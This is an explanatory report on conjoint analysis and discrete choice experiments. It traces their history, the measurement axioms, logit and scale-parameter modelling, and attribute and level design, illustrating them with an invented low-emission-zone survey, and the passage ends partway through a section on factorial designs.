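# Conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments for eliciting stakeholder values in policy design

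## What the two methods are and how they developed

Conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments are survey methods for measuring how much people value each feature of a product, service or public policy. Respondents see whole options that differ in a few features, and they rank, rate or choose between them. Researchers work out from the answers how much weight each feature carried. Marketing researchers developed conjoint analysis around 1970 to study what buyers want. Discrete choice experiments grew out of the economics of choice about a decade later, and researchers in health, transport and the environment now use them to advise on policy.

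Take a city that plans a low-emission zone, an area where the dirtiest vehicles must pay or stay out. The council could set up the zone in several ways, and its planners have narrowed the differences to three. Depending on how strict it is, the zone would avoid 100 or 300 hospital admissions a year. Drivers on low incomes may or may not get an exemption. The scheme may cost each household €20, €60 or €100 a year. Each of these features is an *attribute*, and each value that an attribute can take is a *level*. One complete plan, with one level for every attribute, is a *profile*, and here the levels combine into twelve possible profiles (2 × 2 × 3). A *choice task* is a single survey question that sets two or more profiles side by side and asks which one the respondent prefers:

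| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions avoided per year | 300 | 100 |
| Exemption for low-income drivers | no | yes |
| Yearly cost per household | €60 | €20 |

A resident who picks plan A accepts €40 more in cost and gives up the exemption, and in return the city avoids 200 more admissions. The resident then answers more tasks with other combinations, as do a few hundred neighbours. The city's survey would be simple by the field's standards. Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, reviewed 301 health studies and found a median of five attributes, twelve tasks per person and about 400 respondents.

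The planners want a set of part-worths. In economics, utility is a number for how much a person values an option, and the *part-worth utility* of a level is what that level adds to it. The least attractive level of each attribute counts as zero, a common convention according to Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*. Suppose, with invented figures, that for the average resident avoiding 300 admissions instead of 100 adds 1.2, the exemption adds 0.5, and, compared with a cost of €100, a cost of €60 adds 0.4 and a cost of €20 adds 0.8. Plan A then scores 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, and plan B scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Because all the part-worths share one scale, the planners can add them up for any of the twelve plans, including plans that no respondent saw.

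The answer to one choice task gives only *ordinal* information, showing that the respondent prefers A to B but not by how much. Part-worths are *cardinal*, meaning they also measure how much more one thing is valued than another. In the invented figures, for example, the extra avoided admissions are worth more than twice as much as the exemption. Both methods depend on deriving cardinal values from ordinal answers, and most of their assumptions are made in that step.

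Asking residents to rate the importance of each feature would not tell the council which trade-offs they would accept. Most people can rate clean air, fairness and low bills as very important, but the council cannot have the best of all three. Importance ratings also don't refer to specific amounts. Cost matters a good deal when plans differ by €80 a year and hardly at all when they differ by €2. Someone who gives admissions nine out of ten and cost seven has not told the council whether avoiding 200 more admissions justifies another €40 per household. *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (Louviere, Flynn and Carson, 2010) makes a similar criticism in economic terms, arguing that importance scores do not translate readily into the choices and sums people would pay that economic theory works with.

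Direct rating is still useful, and Green and colleagues list it among the four main ways of collecting conjoint data. Respondents score each level from 0 to 100 for desirability and then score the attributes for importance. Hybrid versions combine these scores with a handful of whole profiles, which helps when a product has a dozen attributes. A choice between two plans yields much less information than a score for each plan, so choice surveys need many tasks and many respondents.

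Answers to survey questions of this sort are *stated preferences*. Economists have traditionally relied on *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do in real markets, such as what buyers pay for a house on a quiet street. But low-emission zones are not sold in any market, and the city cannot observe how people behave in the zone before it exists.

### From rankings to designed choices

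The name "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement. It sets out axioms under which a rank order of combinations implies a numerical scale for each component. The psychometrician Joseph Kruskal soon supplied an algorithm, Monanova, that computed part-worths from ranked data. According to Green and colleagues, Paul Green and his collaborators began experimenting with the program in the late 1960s, and in 1971 Green and Vithala Rao published the first article on conjoint analysis in a marketing journal.

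Marketing researchers kept the name but soon replaced rankings with ratings, which they could analyse with ordinary regression. This proved a robust substitute. They also borrowed from statistics a way of showing people only a small, balanced fraction of all possible profiles. Green and colleagues describe a study of credit-card services with 12 attributes and 35 levels in total, which made 186,624 possible cards. The designers chose 64 of these, enough to estimate the separate effect of every level, and gave each respondent eight. Respondents sorted their cards by preference and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to sign up for each. Many commercial research firms adopted the method when cheap software for personal computers arrived in the mid-1980s.

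The other line of descent begins with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied how people compare two stimuli. In 1927 he proposed that the value a person attaches to each has a random part, so people will sometimes rank the weaker one higher. According to *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999), this idea, known as random utility theory, languished for decades. One reason was that Thurstone assumed the random parts follow a normal distribution, which gives no workable formula for more than two options. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden assumed a slightly different distribution and obtained the logit model, a simple formula for any number of options. He later shared a Nobel prize for this line of work.

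McFadden's model applied to choices of any kind, including real-life ones such as how to travel to work. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth applied it to surveys. They used experimental design to construct hypothetical choice sets, much as conjoint analysts constructed their cards, and fitted a choice model to the answers. The discrete choice experiment therefore combines a questionnaire from conjoint analysis with a model from economics, which accounts for much of the later disagreement about what to call it. Health economists adopted the method in the 1990s, at first mainly to value patients' experience of care.

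Political scientists later adapted conjoint analysis to estimate the causal effect of each attribute on choice. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto proposed choosing the attribute levels in every profile at random. In the low-emission survey, a computer would randomly decide whether each plan includes the exemption, so plans with and without it would, on average, be otherwise alike. The difference in how often residents choose the two kinds of plan is therefore the causal effect of the exemption on choice (the average marginal component effect), and estimating it requires no model of utility. Researchers are still extending this design, as in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026).

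### The dispute over names

Green and colleagues assume that choice experiments are a kind of conjoint analysis. Their list of advances in conjoint analysis includes "choice-based conjoint", under which they place both McFadden's 1974 paper and Louviere and Woodworth's 1983 paper. Louviere and colleagues argue that this misstates the origins of choice experiments, and that the mistake has consequences for anyone who wants to use the results in economics.

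They argue that conjoint measurement is a theory about how sets of numbers behave, not how people behave. When people rank profiles, they generally violate one or more of the theory's axioms, and the theory has no account of error with which to judge how many violations are too many. Marketing researchers then moved from full rankings of complete profiles, which were at least potentially consistent with the economic theory of utility, to ratings and importance scores, which are not. They conclude that conjoint analysis is now a collection of statistical techniques with no underlying theory of behaviour, so that it "is what CA researchers do". They add that the use of designed combinations of attributes cannot define the field either, because every experimental science borrows such designs from statistics.

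Random utility theory puts the error first. A person's utility for an option is the sum of a systematic part, which the attributes explain, and a random part, which the researcher cannot observe:

U = V + ε

The researcher can therefore predict only the probability that someone will choose plan A. Suppose that the residents of two districts value the plans identically, but people in one district answer in a hurry. Their choices are noisier, which makes the estimated utilities smaller for every attribute. An analyst who ignored the noise could report that the hurried district cares less about hospital admissions. An analyst with an explicit theory of error knows to rule out a difference in noise before comparing groups or comparing survey answers with real purchases.

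Louviere and colleagues also distinguish the two methods by the options they offer. They write that a choice experiment always includes at least one option that the respondent could really take, often the status quo, whereas a conjoint study may ask people to rank a Ferrari, a Hummer and a Rolls-Royce that they could never afford. This matters for policy because the value of a change is hard to define without a starting point. The distinction is less clear in practice, however. In the review by Soekhai and colleagues, 64% of the health choice experiments offered neither a status quo option nor another way to decline the new alternatives.

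The argument works against studies that collect ratings, fit a regression and then read the results as what people would pay. It is much weaker against marketing studies in which respondents choose between profiles and the analyst fits McFadden's model, because these differ from discrete choice experiments only in being called "choice-based conjoint". The critics partly concede this when they remark that many researchers who claim to do conjoint analysis are really running choice experiments. Louviere had also taken a different view a decade earlier, when he, Hensher and colleagues treated almost all conjoint techniques as special cases of random utility theory, reasoning that ratings, rankings and choices all imply orderings to which a choice model can apply. They suggested that the term "conjoint analysis" was out of date.

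The term "conjoint analysis" is still used for choice experiments in health economics, although according to Louviere and colleagues, health economists running these experiments stopped using it in the late 1990s. The bibliometric study *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* found that the most cited guidance on designing choice experiments in health came from a "Conjoint Analysis" task force. Of the 35 studies in the review *Conjoint analyses of patients’ preferences for primary care*, 33 asked respondents to choose and only two asked them to rate.

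In this report, "conjoint analysis" means the whole family of methods that infer the weights of attributes from judgments of whole profiles. "Discrete choice experiment" means a survey of designed choice tasks that the researcher analyses with a random utility model, and "conjoint experiment" means the randomised version from political science. Louviere, Flynn and Carson would object to the first definition, but it matches the usage in the titles of the studies, and the objection about error does not depend on it.

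### Growth in health research

Health economists have periodically counted their choice experiments since the beginning. *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Clark, Determann and colleagues, 2014) covers the years up to 2012, and Soekhai and colleagues extended the count to 2017. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) covers 2018 to 2023. The newest count, *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics* (Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues), runs to the end of 2024. The team presented it at a conference in May 2025, while still extracting data from the papers.

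| Period | Studies | Average per year | Count reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 34 | 3 | Clark and colleagues |
| 2001–2008 | 114 | 14 | Clark and colleagues |
| 2009–2012 | 179 | 45 | Clark and colleagues |
| 2013–2017 | 301 | 60 | Soekhai and colleagues |
| 2018–2023 | 1,279 | 213 | Nouwens and colleagues |
| 2018–2024 | 1,560 | 223 | Loria-Rebolledo and colleagues |

The last two rows overlap, so adding them would count most studies twice. Differences in search methods may also explain part of the jump after 2017. Nouwens and colleagues searched three databases, while the two reviews before theirs used only PubMed. Soekhai and colleagues had also dropped "conjoint" and "dce" as standalone search terms, because "dce" also stands for a medical imaging technique and brought in too many irrelevant papers. They found 98 studies for 2015 and only 32 for 2017, probably partly because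 they last searched in January 2018, when databases may not yet have listed all of the 2017 papers. Still, search methods alone can't easily explain a yearly average more than three times as high.

The research has also spread geographically. Britain's share of the studies fell from 59% in the 1990s to 17% in 2013–2017, and Nouwens and colleagues report that work from Asia and Africa has risen markedly since then.

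## How an ordering of options becomes a numerical scale

Going from ordinal to cardinal information is easy for length, because a builder can lay short rods end to end along a plank and count them. Nobody can do this with preferences, which is why most members of a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, regard that conclusion as the low point of a long debate.

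Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement, which uses trade-offs against a second attribute in place of the rods, showed that the committee was wrong. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960. According to *Representational Measurement Theory*, a 2002 handbook chapter by Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, Debreu wanted to show economists how to build cardinal utility from indifference curves, the lines that join equally good combinations.

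### The cancellation axioms

Suppose a resident ranks nine plans for the low-emission zone, none with an exemption. Each plan combines 100, 200 or 300 avoided admissions with a yearly cost of €20, €60 or €100. Part-worths can describe this ranking only if we can assign a number f to each level of avoided admissions and a number g to each level of cost so that the plan with the higher sum f + g always ranks higher. The axioms of conjoint measurement are conditions on the ranking alone, so a researcher can check them before assigning any numbers.

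*Single cancellation*, also known as independence, means a level shared by two plans does not affect which is better. If 300 admissions rank above 200 when both plans cost €60, they must also rank above 200 when both cost €20 or €100. A resident would break this rule by wanting the exemption for low-income drivers when the scheme costs €100 but opposing it as a loophole when the scheme costs €20. The exemption would then need a positive part-worth in one case and a negative one in the other.

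Single cancellation does not guarantee that suitable numbers exist. *Double cancellation* is a stronger test, and it compares plans that differ in both attributes. Let a, b and c be levels of one attribute, and x, y and z levels of the other:

> If (a, y) ranks at least as high as (b, x), and (b, z) ranks at least as high as (c, y), then (a, z) ranks at least as high as (c, x).

The rule follows from adding two inequalities. If utility is additive, the two premises mean that

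f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Adding the left sides and the right sides gives

f(a) + g(y) + f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(b) + g(x) + f(c) + g(y)

The terms f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), so (a, z) must rank at least as high as (c, x).

In the example, let a, b and c be 100, 200 and 300 admissions, and let x, y and z be €100, €60 and €20. The first premise is that cutting the cost from €100 to €60 makes up for having 100 admissions avoided instead of 200. The second is that cutting it from €60 to €20 makes up for having 200 instead of 300. It follows that cutting it all the way from €100 to €20 must make up for having 100 instead of 300. The ranking below, in which 1 is the best plan, passes the test:

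| Admissions avoided | €20 | €60 | €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Both premises hold, since 100 admissions at €60 (rank 7) beat 200 at €100 (rank 8), and 200 at €20 (rank 2) beat 300 at €60 (rank 3). The conclusion holds too, because 100 at €20 (rank 4) beat 300 at €100 (rank 6). Now let the resident swap the plans in fourth and sixth place:

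| Admissions avoided | €20 | €60 | €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks still get worse from left to right and from top to bottom, so single cancellation holds. Both premises of double cancellation also still hold, but 300 admissions at €100 now rank above 100 at €20. This violates double cancellation, so no set of part-worths can reproduce the ranking.

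A table this small is a weak test of double cancellation. There are 42 ways to rank the nine plans so that more avoided admissions and a lower cost always count in a plan's favour, and only six of them violate it. A resident with no stable trade-offs could easily pass by luck. Adding levels to the attributes makes the test stricter. With three or more attributes, researchers need not assume double cancellation separately, because it follows from a generalised version of single cancellation and the theory's other conditions.

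### The zero and the unit

Passing the test shows that some set of part-worths fits the ranking, but many different sets may fit. Part-worths of f = 0, 3, 5 for 100, 200 and 300 admissions and g = 0, 4, 8 for €100, €60 and €20 reproduce the ranks in the first table, but so do f = 0, 2, 21 and g = 0, 20, 40. Going from 100 to 200 admissions is worth one and a half times as much as going from 200 to 300 under the first set, and about a tenth as much under the second, so the nine ranks do little to determine the size of the trade-offs.

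Each independent tie, where a respondent is indifferent between two options, supplies an equation that narrows the range of scales that fit the ordering. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) links the uniqueness of a scale to the number of these ties. In the nine-plan example, setting the worst level of each attribute to zero leaves four numbers. One can serve as the unit, so three independent ties determine the other three.

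If an attribute varies finely enough, a researcher can create such ties at will. The researcher might start with a plan that avoids 100 admissions and costs €60, raise the cost to €100, and ask the resident how many avoided admissions would make the new plan exactly as good as the old one. If the answer is 180, the researcher starts again from 180 admissions at €60 and raises the cost to €100. If the answer is now 270, the steps from 100 to 180 and from 180 to 270 have the same value to the resident, because each makes up for the same €40. Measurement theorists call a series like 100, 180, 270 a *standard sequence*. Its equal steps serve as units of value, and a smaller change in cost gives a finer measurement. According to Narens and Luce, psychologists constructed such sequences for loudness in the 1970s.

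The procedure depends on two further conditions. *Solvability* means that some level exactly compensates for the change. The exemption cannot meet this condition by itself, because a plan either includes it or does not. A weaker version is enough for the theory. It requires that if one level compensates too much and another too little, some level in between compensates exactly. The *Archimedean condition* means that equal steps, however small, eventually add up to more than any given amount, so no level is infinitely better than another. Together the two conditions rule out a resident for whom one avoided admission outweighs any sum of money.

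When all these conditions hold, the part-worths are unique except for an arbitrary zero for each attribute and an arbitrary unit that the attributes share. Multiplying every f and g in the first set by 2, then adding 10 to every f and 1 to every g, gives f = 10, 16, 20 and g = 1, 9, 17, which produce the same ranking. Celsius and Fahrenheit also have arbitrary zeros and units, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

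The change leaves ratios of differences the same. Going from 200 to 300 admissions is worth two-thirds as much as going from 100 to 200 on both the old values (2/3) and the new ones (4/6). Because the attributes share a unit, differences can also be compared across attributes. For example, cutting the cost from €100 to €60 is worth 4/3 as much as going from 100 to 200 admissions. A scale with these properties is an *interval scale*, and cardinal utility here means utility measured on such a scale.

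Ranks record only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. *Representational Measurement Theory* gives an example of why averaging them is unreliable. The scores 1, 4 and 5 have a lower mean than 2, 3 and 6. If the scores are relabelled in the same order, so that the first set becomes 1, 5 and 6 and the second becomes 2, 2.1 and 6.1, the first set has the higher mean. A council that averaged residents' ranks as if they were amounts could likewise reverse its conclusion just by relabelling the ranks.

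### Why real rankings break the axioms

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options a second time. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites studies of this from the 1960s onwards. A resident who prefers plan A on Monday and plan B on Tuesday has no single ranking to which the axioms can apply. Even within one sitting, someone who hesitates between the plans in the middle of the list may put two of them in the wrong order. In the tables above, one such swap was enough to turn a ranking with part-worths into one without any.

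A ranking either satisfies the axioms or violates them, and the axioms cannot distinguish a violation caused by inattention from one caused by preferences that are not additive. A researcher who discarded every resident with a single violation might have few left, especially if respondents use short cuts or give inconsistent answers for other reasons. According to Louviere and colleagues, psychologists developed statistical theories of error partly because simple conjoint models fit real preference data poorly.

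### Random utility and the logit formula

In a random utility model, U = V + ε, reversals are part of the evidence. The resident chooses plan B when

V(B) + ε(B) > V(A) + ε(A)

or, rearranged, when ε(A) − ε(B) is smaller than V(B) − V(A). The probability of choosing B therefore depends on the gap between the systematic utilities and on how the errors vary.

Thurstone assumed normal errors. The gap between two options then equals z times σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors and z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed share of choices. In other words, his unit of measurement is the amount of noise. McFadden assumed that the errors are independent, equally spread and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal but is slightly lopsided. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, and this gives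 the *logit* formula:

P(B) = exp V(B) / (exp V(A) + exp V(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(B) − V(A)]))

Here exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power that follows. With more than two options, each option adds its own term to the denominator.

Take a new set of invented coefficients for the low-emission zone:

V = 0.004 × admissions avoided + 0.6 × exemption − 0.02 × cost

The exemption counts as 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. Plan A avoids 300 admissions, has no exemption and costs €60, so V(A) = 1.2 + 0 − 1.2 = 0. Plan B avoids 100, includes the exemption and costs €20, so V(B) = 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.6. The formula gives P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%.

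Researchers use the formula in the opposite direction, because they observe the shares and want the coefficients. Rearranged, it becomes

ln[P(B) / P(A)] = V(B) − V(A)

The left side is the log odds of choosing B. Suppose that when two plans differ only in the exemption, respondents choose the plan that has it 65% of the time. The exemption is then worth about 0.6. If they choose the cheaper of two plans 69% of the time when the plans differ only by €40 in cost, €40 is worth about 0.8, or 0.02 per euro. Real surveys vary several attributes at once and fit all the coefficients together, but the estimates still come from how often respondents choose one plan over another.

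*A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* (Tversky, 1967) gives the same formula for two options under the name Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and also describes a version that uses only the order of the probabilities. In that version, one pair of options has a larger utility gap than another whenever its better option is chosen more often. Choice frequencies then rank the differences between options as well as the options themselves, and a sufficiently rich ranking of differences determines an interval scale. The full logit also assigns a definite size to each difference, which requires assuming an exact shape for the error distribution.

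Experiments give some support for using frequencies in this way. People identify the brighter of two lights or the louder of two sounds more reliably when the difference is larger, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. They report the same pattern in a 1951 study by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who estimated utilities from the bets that people accepted about half the time. In the remaining bets, people did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often as the utility gap grew.

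### The scale parameter

Now double every coefficient in the example, to 0.008, 1.2 and −0.04. Plan A still scores 0, but plan B scores 1.2, and its share rises to about 77%. The trade-offs stay the same:

| What the better plan offers | Gap in V | Share choosing it | Share with doubled coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for low-income drivers | 0.6 | 65% | 77% |
| 200 more admissions avoided | 0.8 | 69% | 83% |
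| €40 lower yearly cost | 0.8 | 69% | 83% |

In both versions the exemption is worth as much as €30 a year (0.6 / 0.02 or 1.2 / 0.04), and 200 avoided admissions are worth as much as €40. Doubling the coefficients has exactly the same effect on choices as leaving them alone and halving the spread of the errors. Choice modellers write this with a *scale parameter* λ, which multiplies all of V and grows as the noise shrinks:

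P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[V(B) − V(A)]))

Analysts can estimate only the product of λ and each coefficient from the choices. According to *Nested logit* (2026), a technical note on models that sort options into groups, multiplying every scale by a constant and dividing every coefficient by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix one value by convention. Most fix the spread of the errors and estimate all the coefficients, but they can equally fix one coefficient and estimate the scale, as Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*. Fixing the cost coefficient at −1 turns the example into V = 0.2 × admissions avoided + 30 × exemption − cost, with λ = 0.02, and puts the other coefficients in euros. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), school-choice researchers can do the same with distance and express the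 value of a school's features as willingness to travel.

Strength of preference and consistency of choice are confounded, so residents who answer in a hurry can seem to care less about everything. Louviere and colleagues point out that very noisy answers push all options towards equal shares, while nearly noiseless answers push the shares towards zero or one, whatever the underlying trade-offs.

An analyst can still compare the ratio of each attribute's coefficient to the cost coefficient across income groups. If income affects only the cost coefficient, the ratios differ, and richer residents give up more money for the same improvement. If income multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, it cancels from the ratios, so Hess calls it a pure scale effect. It can change how predictably people choose, but not what they would pay. Louviere and colleagues caution that scale cancels this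 way only for small changes in simple models. Respondents are probably less certain about large changes, so the estimated value of a whole programme may depend on how much noise the analyst assumes.

The amount of noise may not be a stable property of the respondent. *Representational Measurement Theory* discusses experiments in which people identify which of several known stimuli they just perceived. Fitting Thurstone's model to the answers gives an estimated spread about three times as large with seven possible stimuli as with two. Luce and Suppes conclude that the random part seems to depend on what the experimenter might have presented as well as on what people perceived. This suggests that the size of the coefficients in a policy survey could depend partly on the questionnaire.

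### What the numbers measure

A logit model measures ratios of differences in utility, within one model and on one scale. Adding 10 to the utility of both plans would leave every choice probability unchanged, so V(A) = 0 does not mean that plan A does residents no good. The model does not measure anyone's absolute wellbeing. It also does not show whether one resident gains more than another, which makes it difficult to combine many people's preferences.

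Ordinalist economists hold that choices reveal only an order, so any further information must come from the analyst. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine Suppes's work on choice under uncertainty, random choice and choice under certainty, and cautiously defend the possibility of basing cardinal utility on choices. The ordinalists are partly right about random utility models. Observed choice frequencies contain more information than a single ranking, but converting them into amounts of utility requires an assumption about unobservable errors.

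The assumed distribution of errors has little effect on the scale when choices are close. An option that wins 69% of the time has 1.29 times the advantage of one that wins 65% of the time, whether the errors are logistic or normal. But an option that wins 99% of the time has 7.4 times the advantage of the 65% option if the errors are logistic, and only 6.0 times if they are normal. Conclusions that depend on near-unanimous choices are therefore more sensitive to this assumption than conclusions drawn from close ones.

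Asymmetric errors can even reverse the order of the options. Suppose a resident chooses between plans A and B many times. On 65% of occasions B seems better by one unit of utility, and on the other 35% A seems better by three. B wins nearly two-thirds of the choices, yet on average A is ahead by 0.4 units (0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1). A logit model fitted to these choices would rank B above A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state that, without any assumption about the noise, nothing about preferences can be inferred from choice frequencies. They also describe a 2000 analysis of choices between gambles, by David Buschena and David Zilberman, in which the finding depended on that assumption. When Buschena and Zilberman assumed equal noise in every choice, alternatives to expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, fitted the data better, but when they let the noise vary in the same data,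 no alternative improved on the standard theory.

The assumption can also fail because respondents differ. A 60% share for one plan could mean that every resident chooses it six times out of ten, or that 60% always choose it and 40% never do. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. In a logit model, the log odds of the first two choices should sum to those of the third, which implies a share of about 88%. The observed 61% could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or that some people nearly always want chocolate and others fruit, while most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's.

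Si tested the competing explanations on the snack data and on a second experiment about similar images, and found that differences between people explained both well. Such differences cannot explain every pattern of choices. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, no mixture of people whose choices depend only on utility gaps could produce the result, so some comparisons must be harder than others. The distinction matters for policy because a share near 50% may hide a large loss for people who cannot tell which plan is better for them. Estimators that let the coefficients vary between people relax the assumption of common tastes but add assumptions about how tastes vary.

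Response times could reduce the dependence on assumptions. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the speed of a choice helps indicate the size of the utility gap. The asymmetric resident in the example would choose A quickly, because A is far ahead whenever it wins. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a majority of choices for B reveals a preference for B, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the choices of A are not too fast by comparison. If B wins 65% of the time, the proportion of A choices completed by any given moment must never exceed 1.86 times (0.65 / 0.35) the proportion of B choices completed by then. They assume that larger utility gaps always produce faster decisions, but researchers can record response times, unlike the errors.

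## Designing the questions

A choice model can estimate only the trade-offs that respondents faced, so a survey's design largely determines what researchers can learn from it. Researchers choose the attributes and levels, combine them into choice tasks, and decide what kinds of answer to allow.

### Finding the attributes

Researchers would normally choose the three attributes of the low-emission zone from a much longer list. They collect candidates from published studies, interview the people concerned or hold focus groups, consult a panel of stakeholders, and test a draft of the survey. In *Stakeholder Engagement in Designing Attributes for a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Föhn, Nicolet and colleagues divide this work into three stages (collection, selection and refinement) and involve stakeholders in each. They illustrate the framework with two Swiss projects on the future organisation of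 health care, and report that stakeholders contributed attributes that the literature alone would not have provided.

Nicolet, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) describe one such process in *Patient and Public Preferences for Coordinated Care in Switzerland*. In a 2012 referendum, 76% of Swiss voters rejected a plan that would have lowered costs for patients who joined a managed-care network and gave up their free choice of doctor. The team wanted to know which forms of coordinated care people aged 50 and over would accept. They drew up a list of 33 attributes from 74 earlier choice experiments and their own expertise. Seven stakeholders, including doctors, nurses and two patients, rated the attributes online and then met to discuss them, which reduced the list to eight. Three focus groups, with 21 patients and members of the public, objected that some of these overlapped, such as having a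 care coordinator and having a care navigator, so the researchers merged them and ended up with six. Focus groups can also help explain the experiment's results, according to the review *Attribute Development in Health Related Discrete Choice Experiments*.

The team chose the final six attributes for being measurable and open to change by policy, as well as for how highly stakeholders valued them. Patients' participation in decisions about their treatment shared the top average score, 4.86 out of 5, but the team dropped it because they could not describe it in terms that met the first two criteria. This is sensible for a survey meant to guide reform, but it means that the results rank the things a health authority can change, which may not include what patients care about most.

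In a pilot with 301 respondents, most coefficients had the expected sign, but paying informal carers had almost no effect and respondents seemed to dislike a lower insurance premium. Nicolet and colleagues kept both attributes, reasoning that the focus groups had stressed informal care, that its value might vary a lot between people, and that irregularities are common in pilots. The premium result could be chance, or some respondents may have taken a lower premium as a sign of worse care.

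### What respondents assume about missing attributes

People guess at whatever a profile leaves out. Suppose the city leaves cost out of its survey, and residents assume that a zone avoiding 200 more admissions will cost them €30 more a year. With the coefficients used earlier (0.004 per admission avoided and −0.02 per euro), avoiding the admissions is worth 0.8 and the assumed cost subtracts 0.6. The planners would estimate a value of only 0.2 and conclude that residents care little about health.

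*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* examines the same problem in surveys about American elections. If a profile gives a candidate's race but not the party, respondents guess the party from the race, so the estimated effect of race may be partly or wholly an effect of party. Adding party to the profile prevents this guess, but the researcher then measures the effect of race with party held fixed, which leaves out any influence that race has through beliefs about party. Omitting party can also be the right choice, depending on the research question, because many municipal ballots in the United States do not show it.

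The paper's solution is an additional experiment. One group of respondents chooses between candidates whose race and party both vary. A separate group sees profiles without the party and guesses it. Together, the two groups' answers show how much of an attribute's effect comes from guesses about party, but only under strong assumptions that the design cannot guarantee. Race affected choices largely through these guesses, which helped non-white candidates among Democrats and hurt them among Republicans. Political experience had a mostly direct effect. A city could likewise ask a second group of residents to guess what each plan would cost.

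Including every relevant attribute can make profiles long and harder to read. *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* (Bliemer and Rose, 2021) cites several studies in which more attributes made answers noisier, but it also reports the view that the attributes' relevance matters more than their number. When the list is long, researchers can show only some of the attributes in each task, but they then need more tasks or more respondents.

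### How levels affect importance

Analysts often report the importance of an attribute as its share of the total range of part-worths. This share depends on which levels the researcher chose. With the same coefficients, and 0.6 for the exemption, raising the top cost from €100 to €180 gives:

| Attribute | Importance with costs of €20–100 | Importance with costs of €20–180 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions avoided | 27% | 17% |
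| Exemption for low-income drivers | 20% | 13% |
| Yearly cost | 53% | 70% |

Residents' preferences are the same in both columns. Avoiding 200 more admissions is still worth €40 a year to them, so reporting the trade-off is safer than reporting attribute importance.

The range may also change the trade-offs people make. One theory is that people focus on the attributes that differ most, so a wider range of prices makes each euro count for more. A rival theory, relative thinking, is that a given difference looks smaller against a wider range, so each euro counts for less. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022) tested both in a laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts, and the estimated effect on willingness to pay was around 17%.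 If residents think the same way, adding a €180 plan could raise the amount they seem willing to pay for cleaner air.

Results from surveys are less consistent. Among the studies that Bliemer and Rose review, one found that range had no effect on the coefficients, another found that wider ranges lowered average willingness to pay, and a third found that the direction of the effect differed between data sets. The number of levels can matter too. Dick Wittink and colleagues found in 1989 that adding a middle level to a two-level attribute increased its relative importance. In the low-emission survey, cost has three levels and the other attributes have two, so the results may slightly overstate the importance of cost.

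Bliemer and Rose recommend round numbers at equal intervals over a range that is wide but realistic. A wide range gives more precise estimates, but the council learns very little from choices between plans that nobody would believe or accept. If the planners are unsure about the range, they can give a random half of the sample a wider one and check whether the trade-offs change.

### Combining levels into tasks

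A *full factorial* contains every combination of levels. For the low-emission zone it has 12 plans, which make 66 different pairs (12 × 11 / 2). A resident might manage to answer all 66, but the number of pairs grows quickly as attributes and levels are added. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* describes a survey with two attributes of four levels and three attributes of three levels, which gives 432 combinations (4² × 3³). The survey used 96 of them, arranged in 48 pairs. A selection like this is called a *fractional factorial*.

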